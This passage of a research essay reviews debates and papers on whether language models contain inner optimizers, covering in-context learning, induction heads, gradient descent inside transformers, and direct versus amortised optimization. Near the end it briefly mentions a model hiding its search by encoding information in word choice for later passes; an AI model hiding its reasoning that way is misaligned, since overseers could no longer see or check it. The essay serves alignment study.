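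Another commenter objected that this fails when computing power is limited, and gave a game as an example. In simplified form, a player picks a random number, announces a scrambled version that is easy to compute but practically impossible to unscramble, and later has to reveal the number. A recurrent network can remember the number, but a network that sees only the public record would have to unscramble it. The commenter then withdrew the objection because, if the input also includes the random bits that produced the number, the network can recompute the number whenever it needs it.

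So a transformer can do without a hidden state, but its number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. Each step that builds on an earlier result has to happen in a higher layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers, whereas a recurrent network reading 500 tokens can carry out 500 updates in a row.

For the bandit problem this makes no difference, because a transformer can add up all the wins at once. It matters more for a task like following a ball under three cups through 500 swaps. Taking the swaps one by one would need 500 steps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in nine rounds because 2⁹ is 512. A 96-layer transformer has easily enough layers for this method, provided gradient descent finds it.

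One comment raised a more practical difference between recurrent memory and the history. A recurrent network controls what goes into its memory, but while GPT-3 trains, other people write the history, so the network can't store information there for later use. Hubinger agreed with Demski that the lack of recurrence wasn't very important, and thought it reasonable to expect more recurrence in future language models anyway.

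### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The rainy-day example suggested that in-context learning might be inference about which rules currently apply. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) worked this out mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assumed that a hidden "concept", such as the style and subject of a biography, governs each training document. A network has to infer this concept to predict the document well, and it can infer a concept from the examples in a prompt in the same way. The calculation has the same form as the one for the letter about the kettle, with concepts in place of the writer's aims.

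The difficulty is that prompts jump between subjects in a way that ordinary documents don't. For example, one line might give Einstein's nationality and the next Gandhi's. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, many examples together provide enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the misleading evidence from these jumps.

They then built an artificial language from a mixture of five concepts, each a simple random process that generates tokens, and trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of it. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, learned from examples in the prompt, and the LSTMs did better, so neither design was essential in this setting. This in-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept.

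These results support nostalgebraist's view, but the experiment's design favours it, because a network with only five concepts to choose from just has to locate the right one. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, each of which was a hidden rule for turning eight numbers into one. Transformers trained on few rules acted as if no other rules could exist, and failed on new ones. Those trained on more than about 10,000 rules could fit rules they had never seen, and their predictions closely matched ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

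So a network can do either, depending on the variety of its training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explained this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. It compared a memorising predictor, which considers only the tasks seen in training, with a generalising one, which considers every task of that type. A model that weighed each predictor's loss against its complexity almost perfectly forecast transformers' outputs throughout training, without using their weights. This is some of the best support for the idea that a network stops storing answers when there are too many to store, though in these experiments a statistical formula replaces them.

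### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked for the parts of real language models that do the learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) proposed a simple mechanism, the induction head. Transformers gather information from earlier tokens through components called attention heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Dalloway". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, because a head in an earlier layer first has to mark each token with the one before it.

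Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points in their training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, this gap grew sharply over a short period, to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump until their design was changed so that they could. Removing the heads from small models also removed much of the in-context learning.

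For large models the evidence was only correlational, and later work has weakened it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) separately disabled induction heads and function vector heads in 12 language models. The output of a function vector head encodes the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Performance on tasks with a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models, although many of these had been induction heads earlier in training.

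Neither mechanism looks much like search, since an induction head copies earlier tokens and a function vector head passes on a label for the task. The function vector results fit task location fairly well, because the network seems to identify the task in one place and carry it out in another.

### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

The strongest evidence for an inner optimizer comes from networks that researchers trained on small regression problems. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of input-output pairs, each following a different hidden linear rule, to predict the output for a new input. They proved that a transformer could in principle carry out gradient descent or ridge regression on the pairs, and compared the trained network's predictions with those of several known methods.

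The shallowest networks behaved most like one step of gradient descent, deeper ones like ridge regression, and the deepest like exact least squares, which finds the rule with the smallest total squared error. When the data contained noise, the networks shifted towards the method that is best for noisy data.

Similar predictions don't prove that a network uses a similar method, so Akyürek and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the hidden rule's weights from the transformer's activations. *Trying to become a shoggoth whisperer* describes the probe as working "somewhat", and apparently better on later layers, and infers that the transformer is probably refining an estimate layer by layer. This is suggestive, but an estimate could also become easier to read in later layers if the network assembled it from parts and never revised it.

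Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) made the connection more exact in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the rule has the form y = wx, and the question is what y is when x = 3. Gradient descent that starts from w = 0 takes this first step, where η is again the learning rate:

w = η × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)

With η = 0.1, w is 1 and the prediction is 3. The second step gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, and the third gives 5.25, on the way to the right answer of 6. The first prediction can also be written as

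0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

In this form, the calculation compares the new input with each earlier input by multiplying them, then uses the results to weight the earlier outputs. An attention head does almost the same thing. One layer of a simplified kind, called linear attention, can therefore perform one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can perform several.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on such problems, it learned weights that closely matched this construction. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also rescales the inputs. The researchers called the trained networks mesa-optimizers.

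*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, a 2023 follow-up, came closer to language modelling by training networks to predict each next element of a sequence, without arranging the data into questions and answers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the networks first joined neighbouring elements into pairs, which set up an internal regression problem, and then solved it with gradient-based steps. The same networks could solve regression problems from examples in the prompt without further training. The joining step resembles the first half of an induction head.

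### How much optimization fits into 96 layers

Maxwell had thought gradient descent a poor fit for GPT-3, because each round needs the result of the last. These experiments show that a few rounds fit easily, at one per layer. Whether 96 would be enough depends on the problem. With several inputs, some directions are steep and others shallow, and no single learning rate suits them all. If the steepest is κ times as steep as the shallowest, then even with the best fixed learning rate, each step multiplies the worst remaining error by

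(κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

After 96 steps, the error falls to about four billionths of its original size if κ = 10, but only to 83 per cent if κ = 1,000.

A network isn't limited to plain gradient descent, though. In *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that each middle layer of their trained transformers improved the answer about as much as three steps of Newton's method. Once Newton's method is close to the answer, each step roughly squares the error, so that 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. Depth is therefore less of an obstacle than Maxwell expected, at least for problems with as much structure as linear regression. Newton's method doesn't help with a search through possible chess moves, because a chess position has no slope to follow.

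### Whether real language models do this

Researchers found these methods in networks trained on simple artificial sequences, not on human text. In *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a writer who had hoped to find "an accidental mesa-optimizer in the wild" reported being disappointed by two papers on the idea.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the idea on a pretrained language model in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They objected that earlier work had trained networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire the ability from training on ordinary text. They also objected that the constructed weights are very different from those of real models. Finally, they noted that gradient descent on a whole batch of examples adds up their effects, so the order of the examples can't matter. In the calculation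 above, for instance, swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) changes nothing. Language models, however, often give different answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered.

Their main experiment used LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it examples in the prompt, separately trained it on the same examples by gradient descent, and compared the resulting accuracy and next-token probabilities. The two procedures changed the model's output differently, and the size of the difference varied with the dataset and the number of examples.

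This is strong evidence that a prompt does not have the same effect as training the model on the prompt's contents. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a language model fits a small model internally, as the regression networks do, because nobody knows which small model to compare the language model with.

A result from 2025 shows how little the phrase "learning without changing the weights" can mean. Dherin, Munn and colleagues, in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the weights of one of its layers. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the input without the prompt is a, and the prompt changes it to a + d. Then

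W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The equation is exact, and Dherin and colleagues show that as the network reads more of the prompt, the implied changes resemble a series of gradient steps. But the algebra holds for any a other than zero and any d, including a d that makes the prediction worse. So the fact that a prompt can be described as a weight update is no evidence that the network is optimizing anything. The regression studies provide better evidence, because the updates in them reduce a particular error.

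### Why fitting a line differs from pursuing a goal

Whether the regression networks meet the 2019 definition is debatable. They move through possible values of w towards those with a low squared error, which sounds like a search for options that score well. But a layer that performs a gradient step doesn't have to compute the error or compare two values of w. One LessWrong commenter argued that a few steps of gradient descent inside a network aren't very "search-like", because most of the work is in setting up the starting point and the error signal. In another thread, a commenter agreed that the networks optimize internally but said that most of the worries about optimizers don't apply, since the objective doesn't involve real-world consequences. Someone replied that the definition never required the objective to involve them.

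The reply is right about the definition, but the first commenter is right about the worry. In the example, the options are values of w, and the standard is how well they fit two pairs of numbers already in the prompt. What happens after the prediction has no effect on how a value of w scores. If the next prompt contains (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same network moves towards w = 3, and nothing carries over from w = 2. More computing power would improve the estimate of w but would not lead the network to acquire anything.

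Demski's comparison leaves out the fact that the bandit player's choices determine what it sees next. The player therefore sometimes benefits from trying a machine that looks bad in order to learn more about it, and reinforcement learning rewards this kind of exploration. Training on existing text does not, because the network's predictions never affect which token comes next. This is some reason, after all, to expect the inner learner in a game-playing agent to be more agent-like than the one in a text predictor.

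A predictor can still learn to explore from text that records exploration. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to predict the actions of reinforcement learning agents over the whole course of their learning. When its predictions were used as actions in new tasks, the transformer improved by trial and error, even though its weights were frozen. The rewards it responded to were part of its input, like the pairs of numbers in the regression studies. A goal that stayed the same across prompts would have to be in the weights, and none of these experiments tested for one.

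## The argument that prediction rewards heuristics instead of search

A language model could learn from its prompt, avoid words that are hard to rhyme and follow the aims of the people who wrote its text, all without comparing options. Some writers thought this was more likely than search, arguing that predicting text rewards lookahead very little and that the computation a search would take is usually more useful elsewhere in the network.

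### Text as weather

In the comments on Maxwell's post about lookahead, nostalgebraist compared predicting text to predicting the weather. Even the best possible weather forecast quickly becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends. A text predictor might likewise be "frighteningly powerful" over a short range, yet do little better than random guessing over a range a few times as long.

If a network guesses each token correctly with probability 0.5, provided its earlier guesses were right, it gets two tokens in a row right 25 per cent of the time, eight about 0.4 per cent of the time (0.5⁸), and twenty about one time in a million. Even at 0.9 per token, it gets eight tokens right 43 per cent of the time and forty only 1.5 per cent of the time. With a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, GPT-3 typically gave the actual next eight words a joint probability of about one in 31 billion.

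Great skill at predicting the next token doesn't change this. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence compared models with people on internet text. The models did much better, but the comparison tested only predictions one token ahead.

Weather is hard to forecast because small errors grow. nostalgebraist gave two other reasons why text is hard to forecast. The first is that people write to tell readers something they couldn't have worked out from the text so far. If the last third of an article followed from the first two thirds, its author could have left it out. *Forecasting progress in language models* describes a formal version of this idea from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The more predictable a text is, the less information each symbol conveys.

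The second reason is that a language model receives only the text, with no separate information about who wrote it or for whom. Even a model that could predict what any given person would say next would have to infer which person was writing, or whether the author was a person at all.

nostalgebraist concluded that language modelling is not much like chess or go, in which looking ahead can find a move that is objectively best. A language model has to guess what this particular author will do next, and the author may make typos or write nonsense. The model's imagined continuation and the author's real one will almost certainly diverge within a few steps. So nostalgebraist expected a network to get little use out of beam search even if it could run one for free.

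### Foresight without exact words

Maxwell replied that even inaccurate lookahead is useful as long as it gives a better distribution over the next word than the network had before. He said it would almost certainly beat random guessing, as even topic models can, which are simple programs that identify a text's subjects from its vocabulary.

Lookahead should be compared with the plain network rather than with random guessing, because the plain network already does far better than guessing. By conservation of expected evidence, lookahead can't improve on the plain network's probabilities if they are already right.

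Still, Maxwell was right that lookahead can be useful without being exact. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the writer of the letter about the leaking kettle will ask for a refund, and that there are 200 equally likely ways to phrase the request in eight tokens. Each exact phrase then has a probability of only 0.35 per cent, but a reader can still be fairly confident that the request is coming. Similarly, we can safely predict that next January in Paris will be colder than July, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day that month.

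Prediction could reward heuristics instead of search even if text has to be informative, because a text can tell readers something new without surprising them at every word. In "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees", most of the new information is in the number.

This kind of foresight can help predict the next word, but beam search is a poor way to achieve it. A beam that kept 50 continuations would hold at most a quarter of the 200 phrases, whereas a network that had learned from many complaints could estimate the 70 per cent directly. So the weather comparison is a strong argument against searching word by word over long stretches of text. It is a much weaker argument against foresight in general, and it doesn't rule out a search over broader options, such as two possible endings for a story.

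Steve Byrnes thought GPT-3 was already doing something like this. Byrnes believed that transformers succeed partly because they consider several possibilities in parallel and pick the one that looks best. Since knowledge of almost any subject helps with predicting text, Byrnes expected GPT-3's weights to contain such comparisons for questions like how to fix an oil leak. This was an intuition about the architecture, and a network can weigh possibilities without searching. It could add up the probabilities of a refund request and a replacement request, as in the earlier kettle calculation.

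Maxwell asked whether OpenAI had removed authors' names and titles from GPT-3's training data. nostalgebraist answered that the point was more philosophical. A byline is just more text and doesn't guarantee that the named person wrote what follows, which nostalgebraist demonstrated by copying the title and byline of Maxwell's post into the comment. Some language models, such as Grover and CTRL, were trained on data with more authoritative labels, but even a reliable label can be ambiguous, since "Julius Caesar" might be the Roman general or someone's username.

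Maxwell answered that a byline still makes it far more likely that the named person is the author, and that a model could in principle judge this as people do. Suppose Maxwell wrote one text in 10,000, and Maxwell's byline appears on 90 per cent of those texts and on one in 100,000 of all others. A text with the byline is then Maxwell's about 90 per cent of the time. Maxwell's argument was the stronger one here, but it affects only the second of nostalgebraist's reasons, because someone who knows who is writing may still have no idea what the next paragraph will say.

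### What a search costs

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (August 2022) answers the compression argument, the argument that training favours search because a search procedure is shorter than the rules it replaces. Vendrov thought this described human programmers better than gradient descent. Programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check, and they often worry little about computing time. His argument doesn't depend on text being hard to predict.

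Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program. For a list of ten items, it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while merge sort, a standard method with a longer program, needs at most 25 comparisons.

Gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best approximate answers within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov imagined a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-adds per step (a multiplication followed by an addition), and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A program's length doesn't matter in itself, but search takes up computation and memory that the network could have used for a better direct answer.

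These figures come to 5 billion multiply-adds. A search that compared 100 candidates could use at most 50 million on each, with a kilobyte of memory apiece. If judging a candidate took ten steps, the search could look at most five moves ahead. Training would have to select 100 small judgements over one judgement with 100 times the resources. GPT-3 performs about 175 billion multiply-adds per token, or 35 times Vendrov's total, which would allow a larger search but also better heuristics.

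The argument assumes that a better direct answer exists. Vendrov acknowledged that some domains, such as randomly generated mazes, have few regularities to exploit and therefore no shortcuts. Search would then require little or no extra computation, and a preference for simplicity could be decisive. New and difficult chess problems may be another such domain. The argument is much stronger for ordinary prose, which is full of regularities.

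A commenter asked how Vendrov's argument fitted with Hubinger's proof about minimal circuits. Vendrov replied that the two were mostly separate. The proof assumed that search was the most efficient method for some tasks, and Vendrov disputed that assumption for typical tasks and current networks.

The post also limits its claim to search, by which Vendrov meant evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Gradient descent might still produce networks that steer towards outcomes as a thermostat does, with internal representations of those outcomes.

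Vendrov also speculated that heuristics might be safer than search. Simple programs can behave unpredictably. One example is a program that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232. An AI that wrote conventional code might favour explicit search with a simple objective, as programmers do, and this could make it more dangerous than an agent whose behaviour came entirely from gradient descent. This is the weakest part of Vendrov's case, because the post gives no evidence that the agent trained by gradient descent would be more predictable.

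### Search that compares few options

Wentworth's main reply was that Vendrov had described brute-force search, which is very inefficient and which nobody should expect to find. Gradient descent, for example, hardly relies on testing points to see how good they are, because it uses the slope to choose which way to move. People also compare few complete solutions, as in the grocery trip example. Both methods still count as general search under Wentworth's definition, because they can handle a broad range of problems.

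Using heuristics to narrow the search largely answers the objection that search takes too much compute. If good heuristics cut 100 candidates down to three, a network can spend a third of its compute on each. Vendrov agreed that people might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, but said this made their thinking "not very search-like". A\* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems.

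Vendrov also pointed out that some methods solve problems without evaluating any candidate solutions. Adding the equations 2x + y = 5 and x − y = 1 gives 3x = 6, so x = 2 and y = 1. Brute force would instead try pairs of numbers until one worked. The direct method, Gauss-Jordan elimination, handles a huge number of such problems, so it seems to fit Wentworth's description of a search, but Vendrov thought it would be strange to call it one.

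In the comments on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut suggested as a compromise that choosing a method for solving a problem may be a search, even though applying the method is not. The solver notices what kind of problem it is, thinks of a method, and judges whether the method will work. If the first method is good enough, the solver doesn't need to think of another.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how reassuring Vendrov's argument is. A network that searched more efficiently would compare fewer options, so it would become more capable while looking less like a search by Vendrov's standard. One commenter granted that networks wouldn't learn to run through long lists of solutions, but didn't think this mattered much for alignment. Vendrov replied that this was somewhat narrower than the intended meaning of search, and that a process could count as search if it behaved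 as though it were iterating over solutions, especially in situations unlike its training.

So Vendrov's argument makes brute-force search inside a forward pass unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a general search that relies on good heuristics. Wentworth's reply removes one objection to search, but it gives no reason to expect that training a text predictor would produce it.

The commenter who thought the narrow sense mattered little for alignment also doubted that heuristics alone could explain human achievements. The commenter argued that building a steam engine takes search, unless long trial and error has already supplied the right heuristics. Vendrov attributed human success mainly to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. Much of the text that language models are trained on records what people found by trial and error, so a model could describe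 how to build a steam engine by relying on searches that people finished two centuries ago.

### Direct and amortised optimization

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and go, raises the same issue more clearly. It has a neural network that suggests moves and a tree search that follows those suggestions through tens of thousands of positions. The network learns to predict the moves the search ends up favouring. Vendrov expected that the network alone didn't search, but was unsure because it had learned to imitate the results of a search. The commenter who had brought up steam engines was certain that the network did search.

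In December 2022, Beren Millidge, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed some useful terms for this in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best answer to each new problem when it meets the problem:

answer(x) = the y in A that minimises cost(x, y)

Here x is the problem and A is the set of possible answers. An amortised optimizer learns from problems that already have solutions and then maps each new problem straight to an answer:

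φ\* = the φ that minimises Σ loss(yᵢ, f_φ(xᵢ))

answer(x) = f_φ\*(x)

Each xᵢ is a past problem, yᵢ is its solution, and φ stands for the weights of the network f. The minimising happens during training, and afterwards an answer takes only one run of the network. "Amortised" is a term from accounting. Collecting the solutions is expensive, but the cost per answer becomes small if the network answers enough problems. (Millidge's own equations are about Bayesian inference. A commenter found them confusing and suggested a version close to this one.)

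Suppose a country has coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and a shop wants to give change with as few coins as possible. A direct optimizer that has to pay 6 lists the four ways of doing it:

| Payment | Number of coins |
|---|---|
| 4 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| 3 + 3 | 2 |
| 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 6 |

It then picks 3 + 3. To build an amortised optimizer, a programmer runs this search for every amount from 3 to 40 and trains a network on the 38 answers. The network might learn to divide the amount by 4 and look at the remainder. If the remainder is 0, it pays entirely in 4s. If the remainder is 1, it adds a 1 to the 4s. If the remainder is 2, it uses two 3s and pays the rest in 4s. If the remainder is 3, it adds a 3 to any 4s.

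The rule gives the best answer for every amount from 3 up, including amounts above 40, which were not in the network's training data. For 42, it gives nine 4s and two 3s. A search produced all the answers in the training data, but the network never lists or compares ways to pay.

The two optimizers would give different answers if the shop ran out of 3s. The direct optimizer would drop payments that use 3s from its list and pay 6 as 4 + 1 + 1. The network would still answer 3 + 3, because its training never included a shortage. Both would handle larger amounts correctly, so good results on those amounts would not show which kind of optimizer the shop had.

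Millidge regarded this as a general difference. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in unprecedented ways, whereas an amortised one depends on how well its learned function generalises. A tree search can play strong chess given only the rules and a lot of computation, but a purely amortised player would have to train on millions of games. Many systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier go program, a network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, so the tree search has fewer positions to examine. Millidge thought people combine them too, planning when a task is new and difficult and otherwise relying mostly on learned responses.

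Millidge applied the distinction to GPT by imagining someone who asks it for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. GPT learned from text written up to 2022, which contained people's guesses about a solution but no such textbook. A better predictor would therefore produce a more convincing guess. Unlike a direct optimizer, which gets closer to the best answer with more computation, a predictor gets closer to the distribution of its data.

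This is a good reason not to equate better prediction with better problem-solving. It applies less well when the likely continuation is also the correct one, as with the answer to a sound chess problem. Predicting that answer requires finding the solution, and if the network's heuristics can't find it, some other process has to.

### An amortised network with a direct optimizer inside

A language model is an amortised optimizer in Millidge's sense. Its training data pair each stretch of text with the token that followed, and a forward pass maps text directly to probabilities. But this describes how the model learned and leaves open what the learned function does internally, a question that Millidge identified with mesa-optimization in a postscript. For some problems, the best way to give the right answer may be to solve them during the forward pass, so amortised training could create a direct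 optimizer inside the network.

One commenter objected that this was the main worry and deserved more than a postscript. The commenter also pointed out that almost anything can count as modelling a distribution, so the label doesn't make a system safe. That seems right. If the network in the coin example had more capacity and had to learn from thousands of different sets of coins, it might perform better by learning the search.

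Millidge doubted that this happens in language models because of their architecture. Direct optimizers usually need many iterations, and tree search also needs to branch. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and no recurrence within a forward pass, so Millidge thought a powerful internal optimizer would be quite hard to implement. In the postscript, Millidge mentioned linear regression in the prompt as a possible early example of a weak optimizer, and expressed considerable uncertainty overall.

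Another commenter thought this was too confident, because nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires and there are very many possible networks without recurrence. The commenter argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something close to search in a forward pass. Someone replied that training on such a scale could produce heuristics that merely look goal-directed. The coin network supports this reply, since its answers match a search's until the coins change.

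The architectural argument is stronger against deep searches that branch many times than against short ones. One reply under Millidge's post made a point about planning similar to nostalgebraist's about weather: small errors in a long plan compound until the plan is useless, so practical control systems plan again after every step. A text predictor could do the same, looking two or three tokens ahead and starting again each time it receives the author's actual token. A short lookahead may therefore be useful even if distant text is unpredictable.

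### Search written out over many tokens

These limits apply to a single forward pass. A model that generates text reads its own output, so it can spread a search over many passes, as in the earlier example of Black choosing between the queen and the rook. It could solve the coin problem by writing that 4 + 1 + 1 takes three coins and 3 + 3 takes two, so 3 + 3 is better. Heuristics might be enough for each pass, but over the whole text the model would compare options and choose one.

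Millidge described chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, as eliciting a very basic form of direct optimization. A 2024 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare likewise lists chain of thought among search methods, alongside beam search and tree search. One commenter on Millidge's post noticed that GPT-4 usually made fewer mistakes in unfamiliar programs when it first wrote a plan. The commenter inferred that the model couldn't explore a long tree of possibilities internally but could do similar work by reading its own output. This informal observation doesn't separate the benefit of planning from that of more computation.

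The extra computation is considerable, since GPT-3 runs its 96 layers 200 times to write a 200-token answer, or 19,200 layers in all. Only the chosen token goes from the last layer back to the first, so the passes are not equivalent to one network of that depth. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a token can carry at most 16 bits. Later passes can also use some intermediate results from earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them.

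Programmers can also run the search outside the model by generating several answers, scoring each with a separate program and keeping the best, a method called best-of-N. If one answer in ten is good and the scoring is reliable, the best of 16 will be good about 81 per cent of the time. A commenter noted that this is direct optimisation, and that training a model to give high-scoring answers on the first attempt is the amortised version.

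Training on existing text doesn't directly reward a model for writing tokens that will help it later, but a pretrained model can still learn to write out a search by imitating people who do so, as in worked solutions. Millidge also suggested that a model could search in a way readers couldn't see, by encoding information in its choice of words for later passes to use. Millidge thought this would probably be hard to develop in ordinary text generation. It would be much less surprising in a system with a scratchpad or an external memory, which is there to pass information from one step to the next.

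## What counts as internal search, and what tests have found

When a model writes out two ways of giving change and picks the one with fewer coins, the comparison is visible in its text. A forward pass contains only numbers, and much of the dispute between 2020 and 2022 was about which computations on those numbers would count as search. Until that is settled, no experiment can show that a network searches.

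### Searching and steering

Demski's answer starts by distinguishing selection from control. A selection process can try out any of its options, measure how good each one is and keep the best, as a route planner does with the routes on a map. A control process gets only one attempt, because whatever it tries actually happens. For example, a thermostat set to 19 degrees turns the heating on at 18 and off at 20 without comparing possible outcomes.

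"Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control" applied this to trained networks. A commenter, Nevan Wichers, had questioned whether the slot-machine experiments gave any evidence of search. Demski agreed that the networks might be like thermostats, moving towards a goal by simple rules, and called such networks mesa-controllers and networks that compare options mesa-searchers.

Mesa-controllers seem less dangerous than searchers, which could work out a strategy for a goal that training never rewarded. A controller would need to have learned the strategy already, and it is hard to see why gradient descent would have taught it one. Demski replied in "Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles" that this would only make controllers easier to guard against, which is no reason to leave them out of the definition.

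One commenter then asked what wouldn't count as a mesa-controller, since any capable system steers something. Demski suggested limiting the term to competent systems that are not completely myopic, meaning their goals extend beyond the present prediction, but wasn't sure which sense of myopia to use. That limit concerns a network's goals, and a network could meet it with or without a search.

The boundary between the two kinds is also blurred. One could describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". A commenter on "Gradations" noted that someone who writes a poem line by line, following intuition, doesn't seem to be searching the space of poems, yet still ends up with a very specific poem. The commenter proposed the word "design" for reaching such a result by any method. The term fairly describes how a language model generates text, but it doesn't specify what happens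 inside each forward pass.

### Demski's other definitions

"Gradations" offers several more ways to define an inner optimizer. One requires learning that continues while the weights are frozen, as in-context learning does. Another requires an explicitly represented objective, stored separately from the network's knowledge of the world. Under a third, based only on behaviour, a network counts if it competently pursues a different objective in a new setting, like the maze agent that went to red objects instead of doors.

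Leaving aside the definition by behaviour, here is how some familiar systems fare:

| System | Compares options | Steers an outcome | Learns with fixed weights | Represents an objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | Arguably, as the set temperature |
| Network that gives change | No | No | No | No |
| Network that plays slot machines | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Transformer that fits a line | Arguably | No | Yes | Arguably, as squared error |
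| Chess program with a tree search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No two rows are the same, so people who agreed completely about how GPT-3 works could still disagree about whether it is an inner optimizer.

Demski also proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside the network. Researchers would train one model to predict which answers get upvotes on question-and-answer sites, then use it to train GPT-3 to give better answers. If the answers became much better, GPT-3 must already have contained knowledge that was missing from its earlier answers, and Demski would have taken that as significant evidence of a kind of inner optimizer.

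Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI soon did something similar in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), training models on people's ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But this is weak evidence of an inner optimizer, because GPT-3 predicted the sort of text found on the web, much of which isn't helpful. Demski had conceded that an image classifier also contains more information about images than its labels reveal, and nobody would infer a search from that.

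### Weighing continuations in parallel

The parallel weighing that Byrnes and Maxwell discussed in 2020 falls between search and heuristics. Maxwell thought that a layer might "optimize" in a trivial sense even when it picks which earlier tokens to use, but that the important question was whether the same machinery could consider possibilities in other domains.

Byrnes thought no separate machinery was necessary, because a transformer learns to compare possibilities in whatever domain it trains on. He and Maxwell could have agreed on all the facts about a network with thousands of small comparisons, each learned for its own subject, and it would still be searching by Byrnes's standard and mostly using heuristics by Maxwell's. An advantage of Maxwell's standard is that researchers can test for it by checking whether a network that learned to compare options in one domain can do so in another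 without further training.

A later commenter suggested that every language model searches, because it scores every token in its vocabulary and then picks a probable one. Rubi Hudson, an alignment researcher, replied that the network's output is the whole set of probabilities, and that producing one such set doesn't require a search. This seems right, because otherwise even a table of how often one word follows another would count as searching.

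### Why a search is hard to recognise

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) tried to work out what search inside a transformer would look like, and began by saying they were still confused. Some cases clearly fit the 2019 definition, such as the tree search in a chess program, but a learned search might look very different from one that a programmer wrote.

They propose measuring optimization in bits, as the 2019 paper does, and asking where the bits come from. For example, picking one of 30 legal chess moves takes log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. If heuristics narrow the 30 moves to three and the network then compares those three, the heuristics supply 3.3 bits and the comparison 1.6. By this measure, Wentworth's efficient searcher gets two thirds of its bits from heuristics, and the question about a network becomes how many of its bits come from comparing options.

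Counting bits isn't enough to define search, though. An image classifier also narrows a huge range of possible images to a single label, and few people would call that mesa-optimization.

The candidates may also be hard to find. Expert chess players remember real positions much better than beginners because they remember groups of pieces as units, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. A network might similarly compare compressed descriptions that look nothing like moves. Or it might search over constraints, for instance by listing the opponent's threats and ruling out every plan that doesn't address them. Researchers who looked only for candidate moves would miss both kinds of search.

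NicholasKees and janus thought the goal might be easier to find. If a search can serve many goals, the goal has to be an input to it, so one part of the network may supply the goal and another may do the searching. But nobody knew what form such an input would take.

They also warned that the usual tests can mislead. Researchers had trained probes to detect "king safety" in AlphaZero's network, but these probes might instead detect how many pieces are left, because the two are closely correlated. Changing the activations gives better evidence than reading them, but it can also damage other things the network does. For example, it is hard to make a network treat 2 + 2 = 5 as true without ruining the rest of its arithmetic. If a probe finds nothing, the network may still store its candidates in a form the probe can't read.

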